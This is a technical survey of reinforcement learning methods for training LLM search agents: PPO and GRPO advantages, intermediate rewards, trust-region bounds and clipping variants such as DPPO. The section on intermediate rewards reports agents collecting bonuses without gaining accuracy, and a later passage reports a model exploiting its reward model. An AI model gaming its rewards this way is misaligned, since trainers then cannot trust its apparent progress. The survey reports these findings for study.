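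| Clip range for the policy | 0.1 | half of the usual 0.2 |
| γ and λ, counted in turns | 1 and 0.995 | the final reward keeps about 61% of its weight over 100 turns |
| Range of the critic's predictions | −0.1 to 1 | the critic can't predict an impossible reward |
| Where the critic is trained | the start of each turn | tokens inside a turn don't affect the critic's loss |
| Attempts per question | 1 | every run in a batch can use a different question |
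| Learning rates | 10⁻⁶ for the policy, 10⁻⁵ for the critic | the critic can keep up with the policy |

The bounded critic and the unnormalised advantages match Qi and colleagues' recommendations.

### Collecting rewards without better answers

An agent trained on intermediate rewards may learn to collect them without answering more questions correctly. *ClueFlow* tests this risk directly. Starting from the same 30B model, the researchers ran PPO with bonuses for different kinds of turn and tested each agent on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed document collection. Every variant with bonuses had the same total bonus budget of 0.10 per correct run.

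| Turns that earn a bonus | Accuracy | Browser calls per correct run | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.7% | 82 | 20 |
| finding pages | 54.3% | 107 | 64 |
| finding pages and answering | 51.8% | 52 | 19 |
| finding pages, taking notes and answering | 58.7% | 89 | 24 |
| the same, with bonuses in failed runs too | 59.8% | 87 | 15 |

When the agent earned a bonus only for finding pages, it browsed longer and often failed to finish. Adding a bonus for the answer made it stop sooner, but its accuracy was even lower. Accuracy rose above that of outcome-only training only when the agent also earned a bonus for useful notes. The best and worst variants had the same bonus budget, so keeping bonuses small does not by itself prevent them from reducing accuracy.

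With 830 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the paper reports only one training run per variant. The 1.3-point drop from rewarding pages alone could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 6.9-point gap between the variant that rewarded only pages and answers and the one that also rewarded notes. Most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. Training on it alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points from the 48.3% the model scored before PPO, and the best set of bonuses added another 4.1.

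Wei and colleagues found a clearer case of reward collecting when they split each run into separate one-turn training examples. The agent often earned high intermediate rewards, but its exact-match average was 0.293, compared with 0.335 when the split examples used the outcome reward alone. Splitting the runs breaks the link between a query's advantage and the reward for the final answer. In training on whole runs, the advantage includes that reward, so a search that looks relevant but doesn't help the agent answer correctly ends up with a lower advantage.

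Penalties for searching carry a similar risk. Liu and colleagues trained one agent with a penalty for extra searches but no reward for progress. It learned faster at first but then shortened its responses to avoid the penalty, and its performance collapsed after about 100 steps. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a penalty of 0.1 per search worked best. Without a penalty, the number of searches became erratic, while a penalty of 0.3 lowered accuracy.

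These results support adding intermediate rewards to the outcome reward, provided that trainers check them against final accuracy, because a rising intermediate reward is weak evidence of a better agent. All three methods also need reference answers or labelled intermediate steps to decide which searches helped, so they are harder to apply to open-ended questions.

### Group baselines

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a group baseline, the average reward of several attempts at the same question. The clipped objective, the probability ratios and the loss mask stay as they are in PPO, and only the advantage changes. For attempt i with total reward R_i, GRPO uses

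A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The leave-one-out method compares each attempt with the average of the others:

A_i = R_i − mean of the other rewards

Suppose an agent attempts the "Revenge" question four times and succeeds once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives the success an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Leave-one-out subtracts the mean reward of the other three attempts from each reward. That mean is 0 for the success, so its advantage is 1, and 1/3 for each failure, so its advantage is −0.33.

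| Successes out of four | GRPO, success | GRPO, failure | Leave-one-out, success | Leave-one-out, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the two methods differ only in scale. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) shows that the leave-one-out advantage equals the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by K/(K−1) for K attempts. With four attempts the factor is 4/3, which a change in the learning rate could offset. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, gives extra weight to questions that the agent almost always or almost never answers correctly.

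Neither baseline shows which query was useful. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a failed run that found Empire Distribution and then misread a passage is penalized as much as one that searched for the wrong song. When all attempts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are also zero, and the agent learns nothing from them. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, about 66% of four-attempt groups are all successes or all failures. A critic that predicts 0.9 would still give each success an advantage of +0.1 and each failure −0.9.

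Wei and colleagues tried to add turn-level credit by sampling a new group at every turn. This raised exact match from 0.335, for GRPO with merged rewards, to 0.501 in a task with one search followed by an answer. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of turns. With five attempts per turn and four turns, a single question needs 5³ = 125 runs. The method also requires every attempt in a group to have the same number of turns, which rarely suits search.

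### The cost of a group and the cost of a critic

Covering 100 questions takes 500 full searches with groups of five attempts, while PPO can cover them with 100. When the number of runs is fixed, groups cover fewer questions. In one of Li and colleagues' configurations, a batch of 32 runs covered two questions with GRPO and 32 with PPO. On WebShop, PPO worked best with one attempt per question, which Li and colleagues attribute to the critic learning from more varied questions. GRPO improved with more attempts per question, as long as training stayed stable.

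The main drawback of a critic is the memory it needs. A critic is often as large as the policy, and training a 7B model with Adam takes roughly 112 GB for parameters, gradients and optimiser data. It also adds computation at every step and needs time to become accurate. For short searches on a fast local index, running extra attempts may take fewer resources than training a critic. A critic becomes more attractive when each run involves hundreds of browser calls or a paid search service.

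Jin and colleagues trained the same four models with both methods, using five attempts per question for GRPO. The table shows average exact match over the seven datasets.

| Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned | 0.325 | 0.336 |

GRPO learned faster at first on all four models, because PPO's critic had to learn to make useful predictions first. GRPO also finished slightly ahead on three of them, by about 0.01 each. PPO finished ahead only on the 7B base model, but by a much larger margin of 0.081.

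That win is weak evidence for the critic. Jin and colleagues saved checkpoints only every 100 steps and, when a run became unstable, tested the last stable one, so a GRPO run that collapsed could get a score from much earlier in training. On this model, GRPO scored 0.350 with groups of five, 0.363 with groups of three, and 0.410 with single attempts. The agent trained on single attempts had neither a critic nor a group baseline, yet it came within about 0.02 of PPO. Larger groups sped up early learning but made collapse more likely.

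Other comparisons also show small differences when both PPO and GRPO train successfully. On WebShop, GRPO scored 0.72 with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.78 with Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning, each within 0.01 of token-level PPO. GRPO's runs failed in Li and colleagues' other three settings, while PPO's did not. The published evidence for using a critic to train search agents therefore rests more on how often training succeeds than on how well the trained agents perform.

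## What clipping guarantees in theory

PPO and GRPO both reuse logged runs, and the argument for this relies on theorems about a trust region. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the behaviour policy μ that its data can be used to predict their performance. These theorems limit the distance between whole policies, but PPO clips the ratios of single tokens.

### The performance-difference identity

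Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π. In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford proved an identity that compares any two policies. Without discounting it reads

J(π) − J(μ) = E_π[ Σ_t A^μ(s_t, a_t) ]

where A^μ is the true advantage under the behaviour policy and the average is over runs of the new policy. The identity holds because true advantages cancel along a run, as the critic's prediction errors did in the three-turn example. On average they add up to the final reward minus the reward that μ would have expected at the start.

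The trainer has no runs of the new policy, so it can't compute this average. It instead uses the states that the old policy reached and corrects only the choice of action in each state. This gives the surrogate, a prediction of the gain:

L(π) = E_μ[ Σ_t ρ_t A^μ(s_t, a_t) ]

An invented example shows how the prediction can be wrong. An agent has two searches and must find one fact in an encyclopaedia and one in a news archive to answer a question. At each search it picks the encyclopaedia with probability 0.4, whatever it picked before. It succeeds when it uses each source once, which happens 48% of the time. An update then raises the probability of picking the encyclopaedia to 0.7 at both searches.

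The new choice at the second search has an average advantage of −0.30 if the agent began with the encyclopaedia and +0.30 if it began with the archive. The surrogate weights these two cases by how often the old policy reached them, while the identity weights them by how often the new policy does.

| Weights | First search | Second search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| old policy (surrogate) | +0.06 | 0.4 × (−0.30) + 0.6 × 0.30 = +0.06 | +0.12 |
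| new policy (identity) | +0.06 | 0.7 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.30 = −0.12 | −0.06 |

The surrogate predicts that success will rise from 48% to 60%, but success falls to 42%. In the old runs, the encyclopaedia was usually a good second choice because the agent had usually begun with the archive. The update also changes the first choice, which makes the encyclopaedia the wrong second choice.

### The trust-region bound of 2015

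The 2015 paper on TRPO put a limit on this error. Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, restate its result, which in the notation used here is

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 4ξγD²/(1−γ)²

In this version the rewards and the surrogate include the discount factor γ. D is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and ξ is the largest absolute advantage. (Qi and colleagues print the bound with a 2 in place of the 4, which makes no difference to what follows.)

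The penalty contains D twice because the new policy both acts differently in a given state and reaches different states. The factor 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps before discounting makes rewards negligible. It also appears twice, once for the steps at which an error can occur and once for the earlier steps that could have changed the state.

The right-hand side is zero when π equals μ, so a trainer that maximised it exactly could never make the policy worse. This is the guarantee of steady improvement that people associate with trust regions.

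At γ = 0.99, the coefficient of ξD² is about 40,000, so a trainer that kept the guarantee could take only tiny steps. TRPO allows larger steps by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, and the maximum over states with an average, which is easier to estimate from samples. In practice, TRPO therefore doesn't satisfy the conditions of its own theorem.

### The bound for a response of T tokens

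At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the 2015 penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a version for responses of at most T tokens with no discount:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2ξT(T−1)D²

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward. The factor T(T−1) comes from summing errors over tokens. Each token can shift the distribution of later states by at most D, so the shift before token t is at most (t−1)D. Multiplying this shift by the largest possible effect of the changed action probabilities gives an error of at most 4ξ(t−1)D² at token t. Summing these bounds over all T tokens gives 2ξT(T−1)D². In the two-search example, T is 2 and D is 0.3, so the penalty is 0.36. The surrogate's actual error was 0.18.

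The penalty grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and D = 0.01, it is about 200. The expected reward can't fall by more than 1, so the inequality then holds for every possible update, including one that makes the agent fail every time.

| Tokens | Penalty at D = 0.01 | D at which the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.0071 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.0014 |
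| 1,000 | 200 | 0.0007 |
| 4,096 | 3,355 | 0.0002 |

The predicted gain has to exceed the penalty, so even a penalty just under 1 is too large to be useful. An update with a predicted gain of 0.02 is guaranteed to improve the policy only if D is below 0.0001 at 1,000 tokens. Retrieved passages don't count towards T, since the search engine returns the same results for a given query under both policies.

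Even if clipping kept every ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, for every possible token in every state, total variation could be as high as 0.1, half the clip range. The penalty at 1,000 tokens would then be about 20,000, so a clip range of 0.2 is far too wide for this theorem to give a useful guarantee.

Qi and colleagues also give a form that depends on the average run instead of the worst state:

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L(π) − 4ξD̄

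D̄ is the total variation summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over runs. If each of 1,000 tokens has a total variation of 0.01, D̄ is 10 and the penalty is 40. This form helps most when an update changes only a few tokens. If the total variation is 0.02 at 10 of the 1,000 tokens and zero at the rest, the penalty is 0.8, compared with about 800 for the worst-state form.

But the average form of the inequality can never guarantee improvement. The surrogate is an average of rewards multiplied by Σ(ρ_t − 1), so it can't exceed 2ξD̄, which is half the penalty. Trainers can therefore use the inequality only to limit how much an update can reduce performance.

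### Trust Region Masking

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found tighter bounds by measuring the shift in states differently. KL divergences add up along a run, and total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The shift before token t therefore grows with the square root of t − 1 instead of with t − 1 itself. If k is the largest KL divergence at any token, and k is small enough, the penalty for rewards up to 1 becomes

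(4/3) T^1.5 k

A total variation of 0.01 implies a KL divergence of at least 0.0002. With a KL divergence of exactly 0.0002 and 1,000 tokens, the penalty falls from 200 to 8.4.

Another of their bounds also uses K, the expected KL divergence of the whole response. Its penalty is 2T√(kK), which grows in proportion to T when k and K stay fixed. The bound works best when a few tokens account for most of the change. The table gives their example of a 4,096-token response with k = 0.0001 and K = 0.01.

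| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| earlier bound | T² | 1,677 |
| square-root shift | T^1.5 | 35 |
| whole-response KL | T | 8.2 |
| whole-response total variation | T | 4.1 |

The last row assumes a total variation of at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 for the whole response. Li and colleagues describe their guarantee as non-vacuous, but even a bound of 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible reward. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they write more modestly that the method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

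Each of these bounds depends on the token where the two policies differ most. Li and colleagues argue that PPO cannot control this maximum, because removing a token's gradient changes the update but leaves the two policies as far apart as before. Their method, Trust Region Masking, therefore discards whole responses:

1. The software that generates a response stores the full probability distribution at every token.
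2. The trainer computes the current policy's distributions on the same text and the KL divergence at each token.
3. If any token exceeds a set limit, the whole response contributes nothing to the update.
4. The trainer divides the sum over the remaining responses by the original batch size.

Computing the exact divergence requires storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory. An approximation that uses ½(ln ρ_t)² for the sampled token needs less memory, but the formal results hold only for the exact divergence.

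Li and colleagues acknowledge that their argument against clipping also applies to their own mask. The guarantee requires the KL limit to hold in every context the agent could reach, not just in the sampled ones. The mask removes nothing if the limit holds everywhere, and if the limit fails anywhere, the bound no longer applies, even if the mask has removed the responses that exceed it. The mask is still useful in practice because rejected responses show that the policies have moved apart, and removing them keeps extreme ratios out of the update. Li and colleagues recommend keeping the share of accepted responses above 70%, but this is a rule of thumb, since a single rejected response already proves that the limit has been exceeded.

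They also prove a result that doesn't need the condition. The guaranteed improvement is the masked surrogate minus the share of rejected responses, the total variation between the policies over whole responses, and an error term for the accepted responses. With 5% of responses rejected and a total variation of 0.05, the masked surrogate would have to exceed 0.10 to guarantee any improvement, even before subtracting the error term. The error term can grow exponentially with response length when the trainer filters by ratio.

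The mask makes a search agent learn less from long searches, because a longer response has more tokens that can break the limit. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the trainer keeps 95% of 500-token runs but only 61% of 5,000-token runs. Li and colleagues propose filtering by the average of |ρ_t − 1| instead, which largely removes this bias but has a weaker guarantee.

In experiments on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B-Base and group baselines, clipping made training less stable than plain importance weighting. Masking kept training stable with a limit of 0.05 on the largest KL divergence or 0.001 on the average. Looser limits of 0.1 on the largest and 0.002 on the average failed separately but worked together. The stable runs are evidence that masking is useful, but the theorem does not explain them, because the limit of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the worked example.

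### What the clip does guarantee

Two properties of the clipped objective hold however long training runs. First, each of its terms is at most the corresponding unclipped term, so their average is never higher than the unclipped surrogate objective. Second, once a token's probability ratio passes the clipping boundary in the direction its advantage favours, that token's term contributes no gradient.

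In the two-search example, these properties are enough to keep the agent from learning a policy that never succeeds. The unclipped surrogate keeps rising with the probability of searching the encyclopaedia. At a probability of 1 it predicts a 72% success rate, but the actual rate is zero. The clipped objective with ε = 0.2 peaks at a probability of 0.48, where the ratio is 1.2. The agent would then succeed 49.9% of the time, slightly more than before.

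This depends on the trainer finding the peak and stopping there. The clipped objective is a lower bound on the surrogate, but the surrogate can overestimate the true reward. At a probability of 0.7, the clipped objective gives a change in success of about −0.043, while the true change is −0.06. Clipping removes most of the surrogate's error in this case, but the clipped objective is still not a lower bound on the true reward.

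### How a clipped ratio keeps moving

Wang and colleagues proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO does not always keep its ratios within the clip range. A clipped token contributes no gradient, but the trainer still takes a step based on the other tokens. If the direction of that step would push the clipped token's ratio outwards, a sufficiently small step will move the ratio further outside the range.

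This can easily happen in a search agent. Suppose that several successful runs end a query with the word "location". In one run, the ratio for this word has reached 1.25 and the clip has removed its gradient. In the other runs, the ratio is only 1.1, so their gradients still make the word more likely. The runs share the same parameters, so the word also becomes more likely in the first run.

Momentum has a similar effect. Many optimisers, including Adam, base each step partly on previous gradients. In the earlier example with one parameter, the fourth step raised the probability of "Empire" from 0.596 to 0.625 and the ratio to 1.25. If each later step were 90% as large as the one before, the probability would rise to about 0.84 and the ratio to almost 1.7, even with no new gradient.

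Wang and colleagues found that 25–45% of about a million samples from simulated control tasks met the condition for being pushed outwards, depending on the task. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clip range at the end of an update. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, although the upper end of the range was 1.2.

Clipping still restrained the policy. When Wang and colleagues widened the clip range to 0.6 or removed clipping, the ratios grew much larger and training failed on every task. Engstrom and colleagues succeeded without clipping by taking much smaller steps, so it seems that the size of the updates has to be limited somehow and that clipping is one way to do it.

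### KL divergence can grow while the ratio stays at 1

Even when the sampled token's ratio stays inside the range, the probabilities of the other tokens are free to change. Suppose the model samples the first of three tokens, and the probabilities then change as follows.

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| sampled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| second | 0.25 | 0.4999 | 2.00 |
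| third | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

The only ratio that PPO computes is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. The KL divergence, averaged over the old probabilities, is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.4999) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.0001), or about 1.8, and it grows without limit as the third action's new probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues proved that the divergence can grow this way whenever there are at least three possible actions.

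Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, point out that this is an extreme case with a single sample, whereas training uses batches. With many samples from the same state, some would be the third token, and their ratios would show the change. But a search agent rarely sees exactly the same context twice, except at the start of several attempts at the same question. Samples from other contexts can provide evidence of the change only because the policy uses the same parameters for every context.

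Sun and colleagues raise a different objection. The 2015 guarantee depends on total variation rather than KL divergence, so an infinite KL divergence doesn't by itself break it. In the table above, total variation is 0.25 and can't rise much further as long as the first probability stays the same. If no ratio differed from 1 by more than the clip range, total variation would stay below the clip range too.

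They then tested whether PPO meets that condition and found that it does not. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, PPO performed best with a clip range of 0.1, which should keep ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. The actual ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, even though the learning rate fell steadily during training. With more passes over each batch, the ratios grew without apparent limit.

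### Stopping early or pulling back

Sun and colleagues proposed dropping the clip and limiting the number of passes over each batch. After each pass, their method averages |ρ − 1| over the samples. If the average exceeds 0.25, the trainer discards the batch and collects new runs. This early stopping ends all updates on the batch, whereas clipping removes the gradients of individual samples while the others continue to move the policy.

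The method clearly beat PPO on four simulated robot tasks, including Ant and two with humanoid robots, averaged over five training runs. Stopping early when the estimated KL divergence reached a limit also improved ordinary clipped PPO on four tasks. So part of the method's advantage came from early stopping, which helped with or without a clipped objective.

Sun and colleagues justify their rule with a new bound whose penalty is proportional to the average of |ρ − 1|. Like Qi and colleagues' average form, it can't guarantee improvement at ordinary discount factors. At γ = 0.99 the penalty coefficient is 99 times the largest advantage, while the surrogate can contribute at most one times the largest advantage. The bound supports monitoring |ρ − 1|, but the threshold of 0.25 came from experiments on robots, so a language-model trainer would have to choose a new one. The trainer would also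 need to check |ρ − 1| after every gradient step, because many runs make only one pass over each batch.

Another approach is to pull ratios back once they leave the range. Wang and colleagues tried reversing the slope of the objective beyond the clip boundary, so that a token with a ratio of 1.5 and a positive advantage has its probability pushed down slightly instead of receiving no gradient. Their final method, Truly PPO, applies a KL penalty in states where the KL divergence exceeds a limit. It reached a set score in 54% of the steps PPO needed on the simulated Walker2d task and 62% on Hopper.

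Xie and colleagues use a smooth penalty instead of a boundary:

ρ_t A_t − |A_t| (ρ_t − 1)²/(2ε)

The objective rA − |A|(r − 1)²/(2ε), where r is the probability ratio and A is the advantage, peaks at r = 1 + ε when A is positive and at r = 1 − ε when A is negative. With ε = 0.2, A = 1 and r = 1.5, its slope with respect to r is 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5, so the sample's gradient pushes the ratio back toward 1.2. PPO's clipped objective has a slope of 0 there, so the same sample provides no gradient to bring the ratio back.

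They compared the two objectives on six simulated robot tasks, first with three-layer networks and then with seven-layer ones. The table shows the largest batch average of |ρ − 1| during training and the number of tasks on which each method earned the higher reward.

| Network | PPO, largest average | Smooth penalty, largest average | Higher reward: PPO | Higher reward: smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
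| 3 layers | 0.16–0.23 on four tasks, above 2,500 on two | 0.07–0.18 | 3 tasks | 3 tasks |
| 7 layers | 113–4,019 | 0.16–0.19 | 0 tasks | 6 tasks |

Clipping was competitive when the ratios happened to stay small, but failed badly when they grew. Xie and colleagues kept the same settings for the deeper networks, so a lower learning rate might have prevented this failure. The averages of |ρ − 1| in the thousands also overstate how far the policies moved, because the average can't exceed 2 over fresh samples from the old policy. The averages were probably so high because the updated policies had concentrated on the actions in the log.

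The smooth penalty may be less suitable for language models. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, its ratio is 50. With an advantage of +1 and ε = 0.2, the slope is −244, so that one token could dominate an update. Xie and colleagues tested their method only on simulated robots and Atari games.

### Convergence proofs

PPO might approach a good policy over many updates even though clipping doesn't guarantee that each update improves the policy. Several groups have proved results of this kind, and Su and colleagues compare their assumptions. A 2023 analysis by Ruinan Jin, Shuai Li and Baoxiang Wang uses the actual clipped gradient and allows several updates per batch, but it takes the advantage estimates as given, and their bias remains in the result. Nai-Chieh Huang and colleagues (2024) include learned value estimates and prove convergence to the best policy, but for a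 variant of PPO with a different policy update. A 2026 proof by Leif Doering and colleagues covers reshuffled minibatches and assumes that the bias of the advantage estimates is bounded.

The October 2026 analysis by Su and colleagues covers training the critic and policy at the same time, with repeated updates to both on the same batch. It bounds the average squared gradient of the expected reward, together with the critic's distance from its best parameters. A small gradient doesn't mean the policy is good, because an agent that almost never answers correctly also has a gradient close to zero.

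With suitable settings, the error falls as N^(−2/5), where N is the number of updates. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many updates and, because the batches must also grow, about 11 times as many fresh runs. To achieve these rates, the policy must stay closer to the behaviour policy as N increases, and with fixed settings part of the error never goes away.

Two of the remaining errors show how little the proof relies on clipping. Let κ be the limit on the average KL divergence between the current policy and the behaviour policy, and H the number of actions in a run. Apart from a common factor, the errors are

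- κ(1 + √H)² from using runs of the old policy
- κ(1 + 1/ε)² from clipping

In this bound, clipping only adds error, because it removes part of the gradient. A separate limit, κ, keeps the policy close. For a fixed κ, narrowing the clip range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the clipping factor from 36 to 121. Su and colleagues warn that this describes their upper bound and that the actual error may behave differently. For a run of 1,000 tokens, the factor for old runs is about 1,064, so the choice of clip range makes little difference to the total.

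The proof depends on several assumptions, and most of them are unrealistic for a language model.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a language-model agent? |
|---|---|
| The average KL divergence stays within κ at every gradient step | Only if the trainer enforces it separately |
| Every relevant action keeps at least a minimum probability | Not at a useful level |
| The critic can represent the true value of every policy it meets | Nobody has shown this |
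| The critic's loss has a well-behaved shape around its solution | Nobody has shown this |
| The batch is large compared with the number of possible runs | No |
| The policy takes plain gradient steps with raw advantages | Often not, since Adam adds momentum and many trainers normalise advantages |

Of these assumptions, the KL budget is the one a trainer can come closest to meeting, by stopping early when the estimated divergence is too high. An estimate from samples does not prove that the true average is within the limit, though, and Su and colleagues give a separate procedure for certifying it. Ordinary clipping does not limit the divergence, as Wang and colleagues show with an example in which the ratio is 1.

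The coverage assumption is that no action has a probability below some minimum p, so no ratio can exceed 1/p. The term for the error from reusing a finite batch contains the square of this limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, p can't be higher than 0.00001, so 1/p² is at least 10 billion. A smaller limit on the ratios could be used if it were proven, but clipping doesn't guarantee one.

The proof assumes that the critic is realisable, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the exact expected reward in every relevant state, for each policy that training passes through. A search agent's critic would have to predict exactly how likely the agent is to succeed after any partial search, accounting for how the search engine would answer queries that the agent has not yet written. Critic errors destabilised training in experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues,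 and even at λ = 1 such errors can change which tokens PPO clips.

In Su and colleagues' main theorem, the batch error starts to shrink only when the number of runs in the batch exceeds a quarter of the number of possible runs. An agent with just two options at each of 20 tokens has about a million possible runs, so it would need a batch of more than 260,000. Su and colleagues also prove a version that counts states instead of complete runs, for a critic that stores a separate value for each state. In a language model, every different beginning of a text is a separate state, so the number of states also grows exponentially with length.

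## Why the ratio misjudges change in a large vocabulary

The trust-region theorems limit total variation, the probability mass that an update moves, but PPO tests the ratio of a single token. A short identity connects the two. Total variation is half the sum of |π(a) − μ(a)| over the vocabulary, and each of these differences equals μ(a)|ρ(a) − 1|. So

D = ½ Σ_a μ(a) |ρ(a) − 1| = ½ E_μ[ |ρ − 1| ]

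In the earlier three-token example, the ratios were 1.40, 0.67 and 0.50. Halving their distances from 1 gives 0.20, 0.17 and 0.25, and the average of these values, weighted by the old probabilities, is the total variation, 0.2. PPO uses only the value for the token the agent sampled, so Qi and colleagues describe clipping as a test on a noisy one-sample estimate of total variation. Any of the three values here is close to the total variation, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens a single value can be far from it.

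### A rare token and a common one

Qi and colleagues give two cases: a rare token with a positive advantage and a common token with a negative advantage. Both use ε = 0.2 here.

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Change in the token's probability | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Total variation estimated from the ratio | 49.5 | 0.096 |
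| What PPO does | removes the gradient | keeps the gradient |

Total variation can't exceed 1, so an estimate of 49.5 is far too high, but the estimates are correct on average. If all the other tokens shrink in proportion, each has a ratio of 0.99 and gives an estimate of 0.005. The agent writes one of these tokens 9,999 times out of 10,000, and averaging their estimates with the single 49.5 gives 0.0099, the true total variation.

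Because PPO's limit is relative, the rare token can gain only 0.00002 before its gradient disappears, while the common token can lose 0.198.

For a search agent, the common tokens include the tags that open and close a query. Suppose a run needs ten tag tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, so the model gets all ten right 90% of the time. If training on failed runs lowers each probability to 0.80, the model gets all ten right only 11% of the time, even though every ratio is still inside the clip range.

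### DPPO

Qi and colleagues' replacement, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), keeps the form of PPO's mask but measures how far the next-token distribution has moved. If D_t is the divergence between μ and π at token t, and δ is a threshold, the mask is

- M_t = 0 if A_t > 0, ρ_t > 1 and D_t > δ
- M_t = 0 if A_t < 0, ρ_t < 1 and D_t > δ
- M_t = 1 otherwise

The ratio now determines only the direction of the change. As in PPO, a token that has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient.

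An exact D_t needs two full distributions for every token, which takes too much memory, so Qi and colleagues propose two approximations. The binary one distinguishes only between the token the model wrote and everything else. Total variation then becomes |π(a_t) − μ(a_t)|, which the trainer can compute from two numbers it already has. The rule is a limit on the absolute change in the token's probability. The binary KL divergence is

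μ ln(μ/π) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − π))

where μ and π are the token's old and new probabilities. The top-K approximation compares the 20 tokens that the behaviour policy rated most likely, plus the written token, and lumps the rest together. Neither approximation can exceed the true divergence.

Like PPO's ratio, the binary form can miss probability shifting between tokens that weren't sampled. In the earlier example, where the sampled token stayed at 0.5 while the other two changed, it gives 0, whereas top-K gives the true 0.25. In practice, the two forms performed about equally well in training a 30B model.

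With a threshold of 0.15 on total variation, DPPO reverses PPO's decisions in the two cases, so the rare token keeps its gradient and the common token loses it. But most of Qi and colleagues' large runs used a threshold of 0.2, which would let both tokens keep their gradients. Their stricter KL threshold of 0.05 would remove only the common token's gradient, because the binary KL divergence is 0.18 for the common token and 0.0095 for the rare one.

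### A few updates that cause collapse

Even at learning rates as low as 10⁻⁶, which are common in language-model training, the policy can still need a limit on how far it changes. Qi and colleagues tested this with the 1.5B model and the 1,460 solvable problems described earlier, taking four gradient steps per batch. Training collapsed with plain importance weighting and no mask, and it also collapsed when the weights were only capped. DPPO reached a nearly perfect reward with either divergence, provided it measured change from the logged probabilities rather than recomputed ones.

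Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest mask that would prevent the collapse. Starting from plain importance weighting, they removed a token's gradient only if its advantage was negative and its probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, but a limit of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5% of updates exceeded the 0.5 limit, and the reward became more erratic as their share rose. They suggest that heavily penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability damages the model's existing knowledge.

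This experiment is good evidence for having some limit, but not for choosing DPPO over PPO. A fall of 0.5 in probability always takes the ratio to 0.5 or below, so a clip at 0.8 would also remove all of these updates if it used the same logged probabilities.

### Freeing rare tokens

The case against PPO's clip rests more on its effect on rare tokens. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7B model on mathematics, using GRPO with DAPO's higher upper clip as the baseline. The model learned substantially faster when they removed the clip for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. Removing it in both directions worked better than removing it in only one. Most tokens that the unmodified clip affected had probabilities below 0.15, and many came where the model was unsure what to write next.

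On a 4B model, the tokens that most often lost their gradient to clipping included "Wait", "Since", "However", numbers and mathematical symbols. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that clipping interferes with reasoning. But the lists also include "the" and the comma, and the clipping counts are not adjusted for how common each token is.

### DPPO in larger runs

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO using a higher upper clip, and with CISPO, which caps the importance weights. They ran the comparison in five larger configurations, all trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems with group baselines. Four used versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The fifth used an 8B model.

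DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher scores in all five configurations. GRPO collapsed in one configuration and CISPO in another. Trainers often stabilise mixture-of-experts models by recording which subnetworks handled each token during generation and using the same ones in training. DPPO without this step still outperformed rivals that used it. Its results changed little when the total-variation threshold varied from 0.10 to 0.20 or the KL threshold from 0.05 to 0.15.

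DPPO also helped with a learned reward. At step 150, a 4B chat model trained with DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a length-corrected test of open-ended answers, against 77.1% with GRPO and 59.4% before training. Later checkpoints earned more reward but scored lower on the test, so DPPO did not stop the model from exploiting its reward model.

### Limits that depend on a token's probability

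DAPO's higher upper clip gives the rare token barely more room: it could reach 0.000128 instead of 0.00012.

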